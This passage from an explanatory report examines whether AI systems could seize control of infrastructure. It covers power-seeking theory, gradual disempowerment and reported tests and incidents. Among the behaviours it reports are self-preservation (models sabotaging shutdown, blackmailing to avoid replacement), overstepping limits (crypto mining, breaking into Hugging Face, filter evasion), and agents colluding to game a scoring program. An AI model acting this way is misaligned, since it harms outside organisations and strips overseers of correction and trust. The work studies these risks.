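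The treaty has no enforcement agency, and any party can leave with a year's notice. In that time, a country whose space industry doubled every year could double its lead. Limits on how many orbits or lunar sites one country may occupy would close the largest gap in the treaty, but the country furthest ahead would have to agree to them. It is more likely to agree while it still needs other countries' suppliers, ground stations and goodwill.

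## Tests and incidents bearing on AI systems taking control themselves

Treaties, audits and rules of command restrain people, but they would do less to restrain an AI system that already ran its operator's reactors and factories. Control could pass from the operator to the AI in two ways. A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, might deliberately gather resources and resist correction. Or the operator might hand over so much work that nobody could understand the plant or switch the AI off without losing what the plant supplied. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly distinguishes misalignment from "systemic" risks such as overdependence, which can arise even if no AI system behaves badly.

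### Why an AI system might gather resources

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteracted these drives. Bostrom (2012) added that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, but that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, an AI system told to cure a disease and one told to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and so with more electricity.

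Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem, which they published in its final form in 2021. They imagine an agent that moves between a fixed number of states and collects a reward in each. Its power in a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V(s) is the total reward from acting perfectly from then on, γ is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and E is the average over many possible goals. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent can only stay off, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, and one that can pick from nine has 9/10.

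The theorem doesn't require random rewards. If we shuffle any goal's rewards among one shutdown state and nine others in which the agent could stay, shutdown gets the highest reward in only one shuffle out of ten. Most versions of the goal therefore favour staying on.

The proof by Turner and colleagues assumes an agent that always makes the best possible choice in a finite world that it can fully observe. It also gives equal weight to every shuffled version of a goal, although developers choose goals on purpose. The claim that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is only a conjecture.

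Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the theorem falls well short of an argument for catastrophe. Money helps with most human goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that counting states would also support an implausible conclusion. If developers added a "Dreamland" to the agent's world, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it could never leave, the same reasoning would imply that most goals favour going there. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that is doubtful, he argues, so are predictions about shutdown that rest on counting states.

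His evidence that AI systems have scruples is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's answer in conversation does not show what it would do with access to a company's computers.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the argument that they will. He shows that without knowing an agent's goals, one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds some narrower tendencies, such as leaving less to chance and preserving existing desires. But Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An AI system that runs a country's power stations and robot factories might have such a chance, unlike one that books flights. An operator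 who gained a large lead could therefore put its AI in the situation where the argument is strongest.

### Tests of resource-seeking and overstepping

A later revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a 2023 experiment in which language models tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. More recent tests have used agents that can operate a computer.

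The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ability rather than inclination in *RepliBench* (2025). It gave five models 86 tasks that an AI system would need for copying itself and staying online, including obtaining money and computing power. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The scoring was generous, because one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. A model that succeeded only 7% of the time would score 52%:

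1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

The models could rent cloud computers but had trouble with identity checks. Newer models are much more capable, so the result is now a lower limit on what AI models can do.

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, tested whether AI models resist being switched off in *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025). A model worked through simple maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in seven of 100 runs, even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind researchers later studied the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The resistance disappeared when they made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, which suggests confusion about instructions more than self-preservation. An AI controller confused in this way could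 still keep a reactor running after its crew ordered a stop.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In a variation of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. Models that can recognise a test may therefore look safer in tests than they are.

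In 2026 AISI measured how often agents went beyond their assigned task. It placed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on. The older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report of September 2026.

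### Agents that reached outside systems

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an AI agent that took resources nobody had given it. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The team found out from a firewall alert.

The largest incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of the attack in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring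 program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. One of the models wrote a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). In September an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

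These agents treated access to other people's computers as a means to an end, much as Omohundro predicted. In the Hugging Face case, the end seems to have been a good score, and nothing in METR's finding suggests that the agents wanted lasting power. An AI system that ran a power grid could cause serious harm while pursuing an equally modest goal. If its developers scored it on avoiding blackouts, it might take control of a neighbouring utility's batteries without permission.

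People were able to stop the agents in each case, but detection was slower. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI could then pause its own training runs without cutting off anyone's electricity.

### A power system that nobody can switch off

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system designs and runs a country's new fusion plants. Over ten years, the country's electricity use doubles and its older plants close. Hospitals, water pumps, food storage and basic heating need a constant 40 gigawatts. If the AI turned against people, the loss would be 100 units, so switching it off makes sense once 100 times the chance of that exceeds the loss from doing without it.

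| Year | AI-run plants (gigawatts) | Other plants (gigawatts) | Effect of switching off the AI | Cost (units) | Suspicion needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 80 | Rationing | 2 | 2% |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | Little beyond essential services | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 180 | 20 | Half of essential services fail | 60 | 60% |

In year 3, the government would switch off the AI on fairly weak evidence of danger. By year 10, it would leave the AI running even if its behaviour looked more likely to be dangerous than not. The AI gains this protection from shutdown without threatening anyone or even wanting it.

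Engineers also come to understand the plants less over the same period. Those who helped build the first plants could explain every part of them. After several redesigns by the AI, nobody can explain why a particular magnet setting is safe, and the people who might have learned have taken other jobs. The government still has a working switch and the legal right to give orders, but using the switch would kill many of its citizens.

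The country is trapped only if nothing else can run the plants. Human crews already cannot control a plasma by hand, and most fusion experiments rely on conventional control programs. If an older, well-understood program could run the AI's plants at 40% of their output, the country would have 92 gigawatts after switching off the AI, more than twice what its essential services need. The operator could keep this option available by running every plant on the older program for a week each year. This would cost money, so a competitor that skipped it could sell cheaper power.

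### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a whole society could lose control in this way without any AI system seeking power. Like Drago and Laine in their intelligence curse essay, they start from the fact that governments and companies need people's work. They add that people would also lose influence as customers. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so people without wages would have much less say in what companies produce.

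Competition would drive the change. A company whose managers reviewed every AI decision would be slower than one whose managers did not, so careful companies would lose business. Their more successful competitors could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live well but have little say in decisions, and a worse one, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if a data centre could earn 50 cents from a unit of electricity and a household could afford only 30, the power would go to the data centre in an unregulated market.

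If a few people owned the AI and kept the profits, power would at first be concentrated in their hands. Humans would lose control once the owners could no longer follow or correct their systems' decisions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could also keep authority in name only under a single AI system with well-chosen goals and no competitors. Being overruled would interfere with whatever such a system was trying to achieve, so it would have a reason to make overruling rare.

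Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include the forces that worsen each problem but leave out those that would counteract it. People organise, strike, vote and sometimes reject a technology. Germany, for example, sped up the closure of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last three in 2023. But Germany could do this because it had other sources of power. Resistance to an AI-run grid would probably have to come early, while switching it off would still mean rationing rather than disaster.

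Another reply, in *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could tax AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such powers would survive, because a state funded mainly by taxes on AI would have little reason to respect its citizens' votes. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for when institutions can protect people from an AI that does not care about them:

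d + k > h

Here d is the AI's dependence on people, k is what it would lose in a conflict, and h is the share of resources that people need. People are safe if d is 5%, k is 3% and h is 6%, but not if robots take over maintenance and d falls to 1%. A much larger economy would help by shrinking h, but not if the AI could take what it wanted while losing almost nothing.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment would be permanent only if all of these stopped working in practice and could not realistically be restored.

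### How much AI runs today

Machines already make many decisions in power systems automatically, but most follow fixed rules written by engineers. Relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and control programs adjust power stations every few seconds. Grid companies use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, sunshine and wind. Some battery owners also let machine learning decide when to buy and sell electricity, through programs such as Tesla's Autobidder.

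American rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a nuclear reactor is running. Automatic systems can shut the reactor down without permission, but AI at nuclear plants has mostly done office work. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, it helps staff search technical documents. Fusion researchers have let neural networks control plasmas, though only in short experiments under human supervision.

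Companies have given AI more control over factories than over reactors. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a machine-learning controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and it went into permanent use there the following year. Google has let AI adjust the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, and staff can take back control at any time. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has long run production lines unattended for weeks, but with conventional programs. In all these cases engineers understand the equipment and could run it by other means.

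Two blackouts show how much a power grid depends on operators who can see faults and work the switches by hand. In August 2003 an alarm program failed at an Ohio power company, and its operators did not realise for over an hour that their lines were failing. The outages spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches manually.

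### The missing evidence

No publicly known test or incident up to October 2026 shows an AI system trying, on its own initiative, to gain control of an energy, propulsion or materials technology. The agents in the known incidents went after computers, chips and information. The closest test, reported in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), measured how well models could break into a simulated industrial control system when AISI researchers told them to. The attack had seven steps, and the best models released by February 2026 completed fewer than two on average and never more than three. Newer models are better at hacking, so they may get further.

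A more relevant test would give an AI system an ordinary job at a simulated power plant and make extra control useful but unauthorised. Researchers could then count how often it widened its own permissions, disabled manual controls or discouraged staff from training on the backup program. Even a clean result would need many runs. If an AI system misbehaved in none of 300, its true rate could still be about 1%, since

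0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, a group of 1,200 agents, the number in the Hugging Face case, would include about 12 that tried to take control.
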